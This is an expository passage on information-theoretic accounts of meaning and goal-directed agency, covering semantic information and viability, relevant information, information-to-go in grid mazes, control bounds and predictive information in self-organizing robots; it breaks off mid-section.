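A full scramble can show that some of the correlation matters, but not which part. Suppose food is in one of two places and a system initially stores the correct place. It also stores 1,000 bits about its surroundings that have no effect on its survival. The system has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its environment, of which 1 bit matters, and a full scramble destroys all of them.

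To separate them, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble by coarse-graining, which means treating several states of the environment as if they were the same. A function $\phi$ sorts the environment's states into groups, and the system's starting state then depends only on the group:

$$\hat p(x_0|y_0) = p(x_0|\phi(y_0))$$

The system's starting state then depends only on which group the environment is in. The system keeps its information about the group but loses all information about differences within it, so the mutual information falls from $I(X_0;Y_0)$ to $I(X_0;\phi(Y_0))$. Nothing changes if every environment state has its own group, and the result is a full scramble if all of them share one.

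Each grouping gives two numbers, the bits that remain and the viability at time $\tau$. The information/viability curve plots the highest viability that any grouping achieves for each number of remaining bits. The optimal intervention is the point on this curve with the fewest bits at which the viability still equals its actual value. Its remaining bits are the amount of semantic information:

$$I_{\text{sem}} = \min_{\phi}\, I(X_0;\phi(Y_0)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_\phi = V_{\text{actual}}$$

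Any further scrambling would change the viability, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert count all of these bits as meaningful and the rest as meaningless. The condition is that viability stays the same, whether it is high or low. Information that misleads a bacterium into swimming away from food therefore also counts as semantic, because removing it would raise the bacterium's viability. The amount of semantic information is never negative, so one also needs $\Delta V$ to know whether the information helps or harms.

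Semantic efficiency is the fraction of the information that is meaningful:

$$\eta = \frac{I_{\text{sem}}}{I(X_0;Y_0)}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, and the system with 1,001 bits has an efficiency of about 0.001.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also use the optimal intervention to define what a state of the system means. The semantic content of a system state is the probability of each environment state given that system state, once the intervention has removed the meaningless correlations. For the bird, the content of a particular pattern of neural activity would include the probable locations of its food.

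Sometimes several interventions are equally good. Suppose a bird remembers two hiding places with the same amount of food and has time to visit only one. Either memory is enough, so we can scramble either one without harming the bird, but not both. The amount of semantic information is the same whichever we scramble, but its content differs, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this as redundancy. Whether a bit is meaningless therefore depends on the other bits, since the bird can do without each memory only while it has the other.

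### The five-location agent

Kolchinsky and Wolpert tested the definitions on a simulated agent that lives in a row of five locations. One unit of food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent starts in the middle, at location 3. Part of the agent's internal state is a target, which initially matches the food's location. At each step the agent moves towards its target, and it eats if the food is no more than one location away. It starts with 5 units of satiation, loses 1 for every step on which it doesn't eat, and dies when none are left. Because there are far more ways of being dead than alive, the model gives the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits and each living state zero.

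The agent's target has five equally likely values, so it shares $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information with the environment. If the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, however, the agent eats immediately, whatever its target is. The target matters only if the food is at one end. For a timescale of 5 steps, when an agent that has found nothing is dead, the optimal intervention therefore merges locations 2, 3 and 4 and leaves 1 and 5 separate. The remaining information is

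$$I_{\text{sem}} = 2\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}\log_2 5 + \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2\tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

and the semantic efficiency is $1.37/2.32$, or about 0.6.

A target of 1 then means that the food is certainly at location 1, which carries 2.32 bits. A target of 2 means that the food is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4, which carries only 0.74 bits, so its semantic content is "food within reach" rather than "food at location 2". Averaging over the five targets gives 1.37 bits again.

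With only two groups, some agents must starve. The best division into groups of two and three puts locations 1 and 2 in one group and 3, 4 and 5 in the other, which keeps 0.97 bits. An agent whose food is at location 5 has a one-in-three chance of getting 3 as its target, in which case it stays where it is and dies. This would happen in 1 run in 15 if the food never spoiled, but in the model it occasionally does.

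A full scramble has a far larger effect. If the food is at one end, the agent survives only if its random target lies on the same side, and roughly a quarter of all agents starve. Each death adds about 100 bits of entropy, and the viability value of the agent's information is about 22.1 bits. This value would be higher if Kolchinsky and Wolpert had assigned more than 100 bits of entropy to being dead, whereas the 1.37 bits depend only on which locations the agent has to tell apart.

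The value also depends on the timescale. After 4 steps no agent has had time to starve, so scrambling makes little difference. Well after 5 steps, even the agents that found the food have starved, because there was only one unit of it, so the information again has almost no value.

In a second version, the agent moves away from its target. It again has 2.32 bits of information, 1.37 of them semantic, but the viability value is about −13.7 bits because an accurate target sends the agent away from its food.

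### What a bit is worth

A system can gain far more energy by using a bit of information than it needs to acquire the bit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger, containing a million joules of usable energy, in one of two places. A hungry system has time to visit only one of them. By the laws of thermodynamics, acquiring one bit of information about the hamburger's location takes at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of work, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. This is about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A system with the bit always finds the hamburger, while a system without it finds the hamburger half the time and so gets half a million fewer joules on average. That much energy is enough to lower the system's entropy by more than $10^{26}$ bits.

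The thermodynamic multiplier compares the two sides in the same unit. A system that had not spent the work on acquiring information could have used it to lower its entropy by one bit for each bit it did not acquire. The cost of the information, in bits of viability, is thus the mutual information itself, and the multiplier is

$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta V}{I(X_0;Y_0)}$$

Information is worth more than the minimum cost of acquiring it if $\kappa$ is above 1. For the five-location agent, $\kappa$ is $22.1/2.32$, or about 9.5, and for the agent that avoids its food it is about −5.9. Since $\kappa$ equals the semantic efficiency times the value per semantic bit, useless information lowers it. If the five-location agent also stored 1,000 irrelevant bits, its $\kappa$ would fall to about 0.02, well below 1.

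Gokler, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2017) argue in *When is a bit worth much more than kT ln2?* that a cleverer system generally cannot make up for a missing bit, which suggests that the hamburger example shows more than a badly designed search. They consider someone who must prepare a physical system before learning which of two processes it will go through. The preparation that is best on average is generally not the best for either process, and the energy it wastes typically grows in proportion to the number of parts in the system. Missing a single bit can therefore waste a large amount of energy even if everything else is done as well as physics allows.

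The multiplier makes a comparison with the minimum energy that information requires, so it doesn't measure how much energy a system actually uses. A bacterium may use much more than the minimum, or something else may supply the energy, such as a researcher who sets up the starting state. The calculation also ignores any energy that binds the system to its environment. If that energy is large, the scramble would add or remove energy, and some of the change in viability would come from that rather than from the lost information.

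### Information gathered along the way

So far, all the information has been present at time 0. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the meaningful part of it stored semantic information, of which the bird's memory is an example. A bacterium following sugar depends more on what it keeps sensing. For this, they replace the initial mutual information with the transfer entropy from the environment to the system, added up over the whole period:

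$$\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} I(X_{t+1};Y_t|X_t)$$

Observed semantic information is the part of the transfer entropy that the system needs to maintain its viability. Suppose food is in one of two places, and a system starts with no information about which one but detects the place during the first step. Its stored semantic information is 0. Scrambling the transfer entropy makes the system record one of the places at random, so it finds the food only half the time. The bit it detects is therefore observed semantic information.

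Scrambling information that arrives over time is more complicated than scrambling a starting state. The researcher has to change how the system responds to the environment without changing how the environment responds to the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore write the probability of each step as a product of two factors. One is the system's response, meaning the probability of its next state given where it and the environment are now. The other is the environment's response, which may also depend on the state the system has just moved to. They coarse-grain only the system's response, as follows:

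1. Start from the actual distribution of system and environment states at time 0.
2. For each system state, average the system's response over all environment states in the same group, weighting each by how probable it currently is.
3. Combine this averaged response with the environment's unchanged response, which gives the distribution at the next time step.
4. Repeat from step 2 until time $\tau$.

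The averaging has to be redone at each time step, because the scramble alters what happens next. A bacterium that can no longer tell rising sugar from falling sugar ends up in different places, so the probabilities used in step 2 change as it moves. If all environment states are in one group, the transfer entropy is 0 at every time step, and if each state has its own group, the scramble has no effect.

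Because this procedure uses interventions, the researcher has to know the environment's rules for cases that never actually occur, and observation may not reveal them. If an animal always goes to the food, watching it won't show what the environment does when it goes the wrong way, as a scrambled animal sometimes will. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also left the thermodynamic multiplier for observed information to later work, because physicists have several ways to calculate the energy required for transfer entropy.

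Their paper gives no numerical example of observed semantic information. Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC* (MC stands for molecular communication), calculated it for a simulated bacterium on a 10-by-10 grid. A moving source scatters nutrients, and the bacterium counts up to nine of them in its own cell and the neighbouring ones. If the count is at least 1 and has not fallen since the last step, the bacterium keeps its direction. Otherwise it moves at random. It loses weight at every step, gains some by eating, and dies when its weight reaches 0.

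Brand and colleagues limited how high the bacterium could count instead of coarse-graining the environment. With a limit of 3, for example, it could not distinguish three nutrients from nine. Their viability function was the fraction of 20,000 simulated bacteria still alive. Because results vary randomly between simulations, they relaxed the definition to allow a loss of viability of up to 10%. After 200 steps, a limit of 3 was enough when the source released one nutrient per step, and a limit of 4 was enough when it released two or three. More food raised the required limit because a bacterium that can only count to 3 then counts 3 everywhere near the source and cannot tell whether it is getting closer.

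These results show that some of the information a bacterium could gather is irrelevant to its survival, but they probably overstate how much it needs. Brand and colleagues compared only limits on counting, apart from two extreme interventions that killed or immobilised the bacterium. The definition uses the smallest transfer entropy over all possible ways of scrambling, and another way might keep the bacterium alive with less.

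The same method works with other measures of information. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses channel capacity in a model of drug delivery. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest measuring the information that flows from the system to its environment, which matters if the environment helps maintain the system. Their example is a person with diabetes who stays alive because a wearable device reads their blood sugar and uses that information to supply insulin.

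### Meaning with and without evolution

The physicist Carlo Rovelli heard of the idea before the theory was published in full. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, credits his own definition to a model that Wolpert and Kolchinsky had presented at a conference. He treats an organism as dead once its entropy passes a threshold. Let $P$ be the probability that this has happened by a certain time, and $\tilde P$ the same probability after one erases the correlation between one variable in the organism and one in its environment. The significance of the correlation is

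$$M = \tilde P - P$$

The correlation is directly meaningful if $M$ is not 0. If food is scarce and lies either to the left or to the right of a bacterium, a correlation between the food's side and the direction the bacterium swims lowers its probability of starving, so the correlation is directly meaningful. Rovelli erases a correlation completely or not at all, while Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble it partially, which shows which part of it matters.

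If food is abundant, the bacterium survives whichever way it swims, and $M$ is 0. Rovelli still wants to call the correlation meaningful, because it could save the bacterium at another time. He therefore defines a correlation as indirectly meaningful if erasing it makes the organism less likely to acquire information that would be meaningful, possibly in a different context. He uses this to explain why people read newspapers, which rarely contain anything that directly affects their survival. The addition makes the definition fit human life better but also makes it much harder to apply, because Rovelli sets no limit on the contexts that count, and almost any correlation might matter in some context.

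Rovelli's formula does not include evolution, although his title does, so one could calculate $M$ for the chemist's frog. Natural selection explains why organisms have so many meaningful correlations, since those that lacked them left fewer descendants. A reply to his paper, *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), treats evolution as what supplies the meaning in his definition. On that reading, Rovelli is closer to teleosemantics than to Kolchinsky and Wolpert, but the mathematics supports a weaker role for evolution, in which it only explains why meaningful correlations are common.

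*The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* proposes placing Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure in an evolutionary framework, and Bartlett and colleagues connect it to reproduction. In a changing environment, a population grows fastest in the long run if its members suit the conditions they meet. How much a cue about those conditions can raise the best possible growth rate depends on the mutual information between the cue and the environment. Biologists call this increase the fitness value of information, and Bartlett and colleagues regard it as a special kind of semantic information. However, it applies to a population's growth, and a single organism can survive without reproducing.

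### From meaningful information to agency

Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose using semantic information to measure how much of an autonomous agent a system is. They leave open whether the best measure is the number of meaningful bits, their value or the multiplier, and suggest that one might find agents automatically by searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximise semantic information. They also suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient.

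This proposal handles clocks better than Aut does. A clock next to a random environment has no semantic information, however high its Aut, because it has no information about its environment. A clock that keeps time with the sun does have such information, but resetting a population of these clocks to random hours leaves their states as spread out as before and doesn't change how long they run, so none of that information is semantic. A weather vane responds to every change in the wind, but its information about the wind isn't semantic either, because it would last just as long if it didn't respond.

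An animal with a perfectly steady body temperature has an Aut of 0 if temperature is the only thing recorded, but it can also score above 0 on this measure. This requires including the animal's metabolism in the system and using the probability that its temperature is within safe limits as the viability function. If the metabolism responds to the temperature outside, scrambling that information makes the body too hot or too cold. The animal then has semantic information because it succeeds in keeping its temperature steady.

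The theory counts information as meaningful only if it affects survival within the chosen timescale. A chess program's information about the board is therefore not meaningful, because it doesn't help keep the program in existence. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, makes a similar objection using the Buddha, whose teachings changed the world but may have made no difference to how long he lived or whether his family line survived. Scrambling his early inspirations would have changed history but left his viability about the same.

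Bartlett therefore keeps the scrambling and drops viability. He compares the distribution $p$ of the whole system's states at time $\tau$ with the distribution $\hat p$ after scrambling, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$, a measure of how much two distributions differ. He then divides by the number of bits scrambled, $\Omega$:

$$\chi = \frac{D_{JS}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}{\Omega}$$

A high value means that a little information has a large influence on the future. The formula does not fully capture this idea, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions cannot exceed 1 bit. Scrambling a million bits of a genome therefore gives a value of at most one millionth, however great the consequences.

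A larger problem for a measure of agency is that any consequence now counts, no matter what it affects. If a pebble's position determines whether an avalanche starts, that position has a high causal leverage density, even though the pebble neither uses the information nor benefits from it.

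## Information that a given goal requires

Stating a goal in advance makes it clear which consequences count. Daniel Polani, Naftali Tishby and colleagues write the goal as a utility function and calculate the least information about the environment that an agent must use to achieve it. They treat this minimum as the information that goal-directed behaviour requires. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection to goals chosen by a scientist applies here, but the method also covers goals other than survival, such as winning at chess.

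Organisms use energy to process information. In *What do You Want to do Today?*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) cite estimates that the retina uses 10% of a resting blowfly's energy and the brain uses 20% of a human's. They assume that evolution therefore favours organisms that process no more information than they need. One can calculate the minimum information a goal requires without this assumption, but the assumption is the reason to expect real animals to come close to that minimum.

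### The least information for a level of success

Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, begin with the idea that information about the world is relevant to an agent only if it can guide the agent's actions. They therefore measure how much the agent's action $A$ depends on the environment's state $Y$. A policy $p(a|y)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the utility $U(a,y)$ is a number for how good action $a$ is in state $y$. Relevant information is the least mutual information with which any policy reaches an average utility of $u$:

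$$I_{\text{rel}}(u) = \min_{p(a|y)} I(Y;A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[U(A,Y)] \ge u$$

If the same action is best in every state, the relevant information is 0, because the agent can act well without observing the state. If every state has a different best action and the agent must always choose it, the relevant information is $H(Y)$, the total uncertainty about the environment.

The minimum matters because a policy can use more information than the goal requires. Suppose that in one of two equally likely states only action 1 is good, while in the other actions 1 and 2 are equally good. An agent that chooses among the good actions with equal probability uses 0.31 bits of information about the state, since its behaviour differs between the states. It would do as well by always choosing action 1, which requires no information about the state.

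Polani and colleagues let $u$ fall below the best possible value and explain why with a quiz show. A contestant chooses between two doors, one hiding 100,000 units of money and the other nothing. Always choosing the better door takes 1 bit. It still takes 1 bit if the worse door hides 99,999 units, although hardly anyone would care which door they opened. If the contestant accepts an average loss of half a unit, the relevant information drops to 0.

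Decision theorists already had the value of information, which is the gain in utility from knowing something. It is measured in units of utility, such as money, while relevant information is measured in bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory has a counterpart of each, with viability in place of utility.

### Deriving the policy

The constraint on utility becomes part of a single quantity to minimise if one introduces a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$, which sets how much utility counts against information:

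$$\min_{p(a|y)} \; I(Y;A) - \beta\, E[U(A,Y)]$$

It is easiest to measure information with natural logarithms here. Written out, with a second multiplier $\lambda(y)$ that makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the quantity is

$$\sum_{y,a} p(y)p(a|y)\left[\ln\frac{p(a|y)}{p(a)} - \beta U(a,y)\right] + \sum_y \lambda(y)\left[\sum_a p(a|y) - 1\right]$$

Now change one probability $p(a|y)$ slightly. This alters the numerator in the logarithm and also the overall frequency $p(a)$, but these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to 0 leaves

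$$p(y)\ln\frac{p(a|y)}{p(a)} - \beta\, p(y)U(a,y) + \lambda(y) = 0$$

Solving for $p(a|y)$, and collecting everything that depends only on $y$ into a normalising factor $Z(y)$, gives the policy:

$$p(a|y) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta U(a,y)}}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \sum_a p(a)\,e^{\beta U(a,y)}$$

The agent starts from its habits, $p(a)$, and shifts towards actions that are good in the present state. If $\beta$ is 0, it follows its habits in every state, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the best action in each state. Still and Precup found a similar policy when they traded off an exploring agent's reward against the complexity of its behaviour. Their trade-off parameter acts like a temperature, and when it is high, simplicity matters more than reward.

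The formula does not yet give the answer, because the habits themselves depend on the policy through $p(a) = \sum_y p(y)p(a|y)$. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which engineers use to calculate how far they can compress data at a given level of distortion, solves the two equations in turn:

1. Guess the habits $p(a)$, giving every action some probability.
2. Calculate the policy $p(a|y)$ from those habits.
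3. Calculate new habits by averaging the policy over the environment's states.
4. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

Each step minimises the same quantity over one of the two unknowns while the other stays fixed, so the quantity can never rise.

### Food to the left or to the right

Suppose the environment has four equally likely states, with food to the left in two and to the right in the other two. The agent moves left or right, and its utility is 1 if it moves towards the food and 0 otherwise. Identifying the state takes 2 bits of information, but always moving towards the food takes only 1, because the agent doesn't need to distinguish between states with food on the same side.

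If the agent goes the wrong way in a fraction $e$ of cases, equally often in every state, its action still carries

$$I(Y;A) = 1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

By symmetry both actions are equally common under the best policy, so the formula above gives a success rate of $e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$, where the $e$ raised to the power $\beta$ is the base of natural logarithms. The first bits an agent uses raise its success most:

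| Information used (bits) | Success rate | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 79% | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 2.09 |
| 1 | 100% | infinite |

Half a bit of information is enough for about 89% success, and another half bit adds only 11 percentage points. The algorithm finds this policy even from a poor initial guess. With $\beta$ at 2.09 and a guess that the agent goes left 90% of the time, the estimated share of left moves falls from 0.90 to 0.76, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.52, and continues towards 0.5.

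Polani and colleagues found an equally steep start in a model of a colony of cells that has to reach 100 cells to reproduce. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth. With probability 0.4 the staked cells double in number, and otherwise they all die. A fixed fraction of the remaining cells is lost either way. The state is the colony's size and the action is the number of cells it stakes. The utility of a stake is the colony's chance of eventually reproducing, which depends on its later stakes. The calculation therefore alternates between working out that chance under the current policy and improving the policy. It converged in every case Polani and colleagues tried, but they had no proof that it always does.

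When half of the unstaked cells die at each step, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.28, averaged over starting sizes, and uses 4.84 bits of information about the colony's size. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.27 uses only 1.73 bits, and one that uses almost none still reaches 0.20. A harder task does not always require more information. As the share of unstaked cells that die at each step rises from 0 to 10% and then 50%, the best chance of success falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and then 0.28, while the information required goes from 3.70 bits to 5.36 and then 4.84.

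### Information-to-go

The colony needs 4.84 bits for one decision, but reaching a goal usually takes many. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani extend the calculation to whole sequences of decisions. They compare a route through a maze to a coded message. If we replace every junction with a roundabout, the traveller only chooses between leaving and going on at each exit, so any route becomes a string of yes-or-no choices. The length of the shortest string that leads to the goal is the number of binary decisions the journey requires.

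For environments that involve chance, they generalise this to information-to-go. It compares the probability of the future, given the present state and action, with a simple prior $\hat p$ in which every later state and action is independent of the rest:

$$\mathcal{I}(y_t,a_t) = E\left[\log_2\frac{p(y_{t+1},a_{t+1},y_{t+2},a_{t+2},\ldots|y_t,a_t)}{\hat p(y_{t+1})\,\hat p(a_{t+1})\,\hat p(y_{t+2})\,\hat p(a_{t+2})\cdots}\right]$$

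The prior over states is uniform, and the prior over actions is the policy averaged over it. Because the environment's next state depends only on its present state and the action, one can split off a single step:

$$\mathcal{I}(y_t,a_t) = E\left[\log_2\frac{p(y_{t+1}|y_t,a_t)}{\hat p(y_{t+1})} + \log_2\frac{p(a_{t+1}|y_{t+1})}{\hat p(a_{t+1})} + \mathcal{I}(y_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

The first term is the environment's response to the action and the second is the agent's next decision. This has the same form as the Bellman equation, with which researchers in reinforcement learning calculate the total reward to expect from a state by adding the next reward to the total expected afterwards. If $Q(y,a)$ is that expected total after action $a$, the quantity to minimise is the free energy $F = \mathcal{I} - \beta Q$, a name Tishby and Polani take from the analogous quantity in physics. With natural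 logarithms again, the policy is

$$p(a|y) = \frac{\hat p(a)\,e^{-F(y,a)}}{Z(y)}$$

which is the single-decision policy with $-F$ in place of $\beta U$.

Tishby and Polani tested this on a small maze, where an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches the opposite corner. When $\beta$ is small, the agent moves almost at random and takes longer to arrive. As $\beta$ rises, its moves become more precise and its route shorter. When several routes are equally short, the method picks the one with the least information-to-go, while ordinary reinforcement learning ranks them equally.

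They also describe a perfectly adapted environment, in which the probability of each next state rises exponentially with its reward. In such an environment, an agent that maximises how much it can predict about the future also maximises its reward. In most environments the two goals differ, because much of what an agent could predict doesn't affect its reward.

Information-to-go is not quite the price an agent pays, however, because it includes the environment's response. If moves always succeed and the prior treats all $N$ cells of a grid as equally likely, the environment's term is $\log_2 N$ bits for every step, whichever way the agent goes. In a grid of 25 cells that is about 4.6 bits per step, so a long route costs more than a short one even if the agent makes no decisions. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, observe that including this term makes agents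 prefer short routes even under tight limits on information. They drop it and count only the agent's decisions:

$$D(y_t) = E\left[\log_2\frac{p(a_t|y_t)}{\hat p(a_t)} + D(y_{t+1})\right]$$

$\hat p(a)$ is the agent's average mix of actions over the cells it passes through before it reaches the goal, weighted by how often it visits each cell, because cells it rarely visits should hardly affect its habits.

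### Routes, corners and subgoals

Archer and colleagues applied this to agents that move around a grid. In a 5 by 5 grid, the trip between the centre and a corner takes 4 steps either way, but going to the corner requires 1.42 bits and going to the centre requires 5.42 bits. An agent heading for a corner can use the same two moves everywhere, because the wall stops it if it goes too far in either direction. An agent heading for the centre has to know when to stop, and which way to turn if it overshoots.

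As the penalty on using information grows, corners come to incur a lower penalty to reach than the cells between them, so the agent uses them as waypoints. In a larger grid, an agent whose goal lies near the centre does better to go to a corner first and come back along the diagonal. Hikers in fog do something similar, called aiming off. They deliberately walk to one side of their destination so that when they meet a fence, they know which way to follow it. van Dijk and Polani (2011) study this effect more generally in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, asking how a decision made now can reduce the sensory information an agent has to process later.

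The corners take little information to reach only because an agent that bumps into a wall loses just one step. Archer and colleagues expect that with a heavier penalty, agents would avoid walls and the corners would become harder to reach. The distorted geometry therefore comes from the walls and the penalty as much as from the agent's limits.

Archer and colleagues consider an agent that starts in a corner and must reach the adjacent cell. When using information is penalized very heavily, the agent's policy is nearly the same mix of moves everywhere, and in the corner it makes the one useful move only about 1.6% of the time. The total penalty for steps and information is 73.9. If the agent first heads for the cell diagonally next to the corner and then switches to a different policy to reach its goal, the penalty falls by 85%, to 10.92. This calculation leaves out the information the agent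 needs to keep track of which policy it is following, so 85% is an upper limit on what the subgoal saves. Archer and colleagues acknowledge the omission and expect that a complete account must include this information.

van Dijk and colleagues locate subgoals differently, by asking how much an agent has to remember about its own goal. Their agent lives in a building of six rooms, and its goal $G$ can be any cell in any room. They minimise the information that its actions carry about the goal, given where it is:

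$$\min_{p(a|y,g)} \; I(G;A|Y) - \beta\, E[U(Y,G,A)]$$

The agent achieves close to 90% of the best performance with half the information about its goal that the best performance requires. It needs the most information in central cells, where the goal could lie in any direction, and in cells where routes to different doorways cross. It often needs less in a doorway than in the neighbouring cells, because only two moves are useful there.

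They also measure how much of the information an agent needs in a cell is new, meaning that its earlier moves didn't depend on it. A bee flying out to feed has to know which patch of flowers it is heading for, but it doesn't need to know which flower until it arrives. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) treats the places where an agent needs new information about its goal as subgoals, and uses them to build a policy in layers. *Hierarchical Behaviours*, by van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, examines how such layers affect the information that an optimally acting agent has to process. This work suggests that some of the structure in purposeful behaviour, such as travelling by landmarks, may come from using less information rather than from the goal. The evidence all comes from simulated grids, though, and Archer and colleagues only propose an experiment to test whether people's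 estimates of distance show the same distortions.

### The most that a bit of measurement can do

Relevant information depends on a utility function, but one limit holds for every controller. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a controller that tries to reduce the entropy of something, as a thermostat narrows the range of temperatures in a room. An open-loop controller acts without looking, while a closed-loop controller chooses its action after a measurement. If $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that any single action can achieve without looking, then

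$$H(Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1}) \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(Y_t;A_t)$$

Each bit of measurement can therefore lower the entropy by at most one bit more than acting blindly could. One can prove this by looking at the cases in which the controller takes one particular action $a$. Within those cases it behaves like an open-loop controller, so the entropy falls by at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$. Averaging over actions gives

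$$H(Y_t|A_t) - H(Y_{t+1}|A_t) \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}$$

Since $H(Y_t) = H(Y_t|A_t) + I(Y_t;A_t)$, and $H(Y_{t+1})$ is at least as large as $H(Y_{t+1}|A_t)$, the bound follows.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a system that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. Without measuring the system, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, because flipping an unknown bit leaves it unknown. If the controller measures the bit and flips it only when it is 1, the system always ends at 0. One bit of information from the measurement removes one bit of entropy, the most the bound allows.

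The bound also sets a minimum on the information needed to hold an unstable system in place. If every available action doubles the range of positions a chaotic system might occupy, the controller must measure at least 1 bit per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to other convex cost functions. The paper also applies an information-based theory of control to reducing drag in a turbulent flow.

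The limit is consistent with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's hamburger example, where a single bit made a difference of more than $10^{26}$ bits, because $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that blind action can achieve from any starting distribution, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* makes explicit. In one such distribution the hamburger is always on the left, so a system that always goes left eats every time without looking. The blind term is therefore enormous, and the bound permits the hungry system's gain but barely constrains it. The bound is tight for a system like the flipped bit, where blind action achieves nothing, and loose wherever a lucky guess would release a large store of energy.

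### Cheap goals and expensive ones

The amount of information a goal requires does not measure goal-directedness, so an agent using 5 bits does not necessarily pursue its goal more strongly than one using 1. In the grid, an agent going to the corner and an agent going to the centre may both take the shortest route every time, but the second needs nearly four times as much information. If food always lies to the north, an agent can pursue it without fail for its whole life using 0 bits.

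The information required can also change when the goal stays the same. The controller of the one-bit system needs 1 bit with a flip switch, but it would need no measurement if it had a reset button that always set the system to 0. An agent's body can reduce the information needed in a similar way, and so can another agent. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, studies how the body can take over some of the decision-making. Trendafilov, Polani and Ferscha, in *Information-theoretic Cost of Decision-making in Joint Action*, simulate pairs of agents that move a single object around a grid, and examine how the information one agent needs depends on how far its partner cooperates.

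A low information requirement therefore does not show weak goal-directedness, nor does a high one show that a system has a goal. A weather vane that distinguishes eight equally common wind directions carries 3 bits about the wind, more than the forager in the four-state example could need. *Information bounds production in replicator systems* (2024) models self-copying molecules under changing light and finds that the mixture can carry a memory of past conditions that raises its output. Few people would say that the mixture is trying to do anything, even though it benefits from information.

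The mathematics allows a stronger version of this objection. Take any policy at all that gives every action some probability in every state, and define the utility as

$$U(a,y) = \ln\frac{p(a|y)}{p(a)}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the formula for the best policy returns the policy we started with. Every such behaviour, however aimless, therefore pursues some goal using the least information possible. Finding such a goal does not show that a system has a goal unless the allowed utilities are restricted. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) instead measures how well a given utility predicts the system's behaviour.

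Because a given success rate requires a minimum amount of information, we can infer from an agent's success the least information its actions must carry. If a forager in the four-state example goes the right way 89% of the time, its actions must carry at least half a bit about the food, whatever mechanism it uses. That information need not come from its senses. If the food alternated between left and right, a forager that alternated in step could find it every time without ever detecting it, and its actions would carry a full bit about the food's position.

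The minimum depends on the goal and the available actions, and a particular agent may use far more. For example, Kolchinsky and Wolpert's five-location agent has 1.37 bits of semantic information, calculated with the way it uses its target held fixed. An agent with the best possible policy for the same task heads left if the food is at the left end, right if it is at the right end, and in a random direction otherwise. It also eats every time, but its choice of direction carries only 0.4 bits about the food.

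## Agent-like behaviour without a goal

Calculating relevant information requires choosing a goal first. In *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, Martius, Der and Ay (2013) instead simulated robots that have no task. They asked whether a robot could develop skills if its only objective were to gain information about its body and its interaction with the world. Each robot continually adjusts its own controller to raise a quantity calculated only from its sensor readings. One robot rolls, climbs over an obstacle and turns back at a wall, although nobody programmed it to do any of these things.

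### Variety and predictability

The quantity is predictive information, the information that a process's past carries about its future. A robot cannot sample its entire past and future, so the Leipzig group uses two successive sensor readings instead:

$$I(S_{t+1};S_t) = H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1}|S_t)$$

This is the formula for Aut* with sensor readings in place of system states. The first term is large if the readings vary a lot. The second is small if each reading makes the next one predictable. Three sensors, each with four possible readings, show why a robot needs both:

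| Sensor | Uncertainty about the next reading | Uncertainty left once the present reading is known | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same reading | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Gives a random reading each time | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Cycles through the four readings in order | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A robot that stands still and a robot that twitches at random both score 0. A sensor with four possible readings can score at most 2 bits, and only if all four readings are equally common and each one determines the next.

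Predictive information calculated from two successive readings can miss a pattern that spans more than two. A sensor that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 has a one-step predictive information of 0, because each reading is followed by 0 as often as by 1. Its whole past shows exactly where it is in the pattern, so the full predictive information is 2 bits. Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009), in *Higher coordination with less control*, accept that the one-step version will not come close to the full quantity in a real robot, whose next reading depends on more than its present one. They use it because earlier experiments had shown that it works as a drive.

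### Towards instability

Most sensors give continuous readings. Suppose the next reading is a fixed fraction $L$ of the present one plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$S_{t+1} = L\,S_t + \xi_t$$

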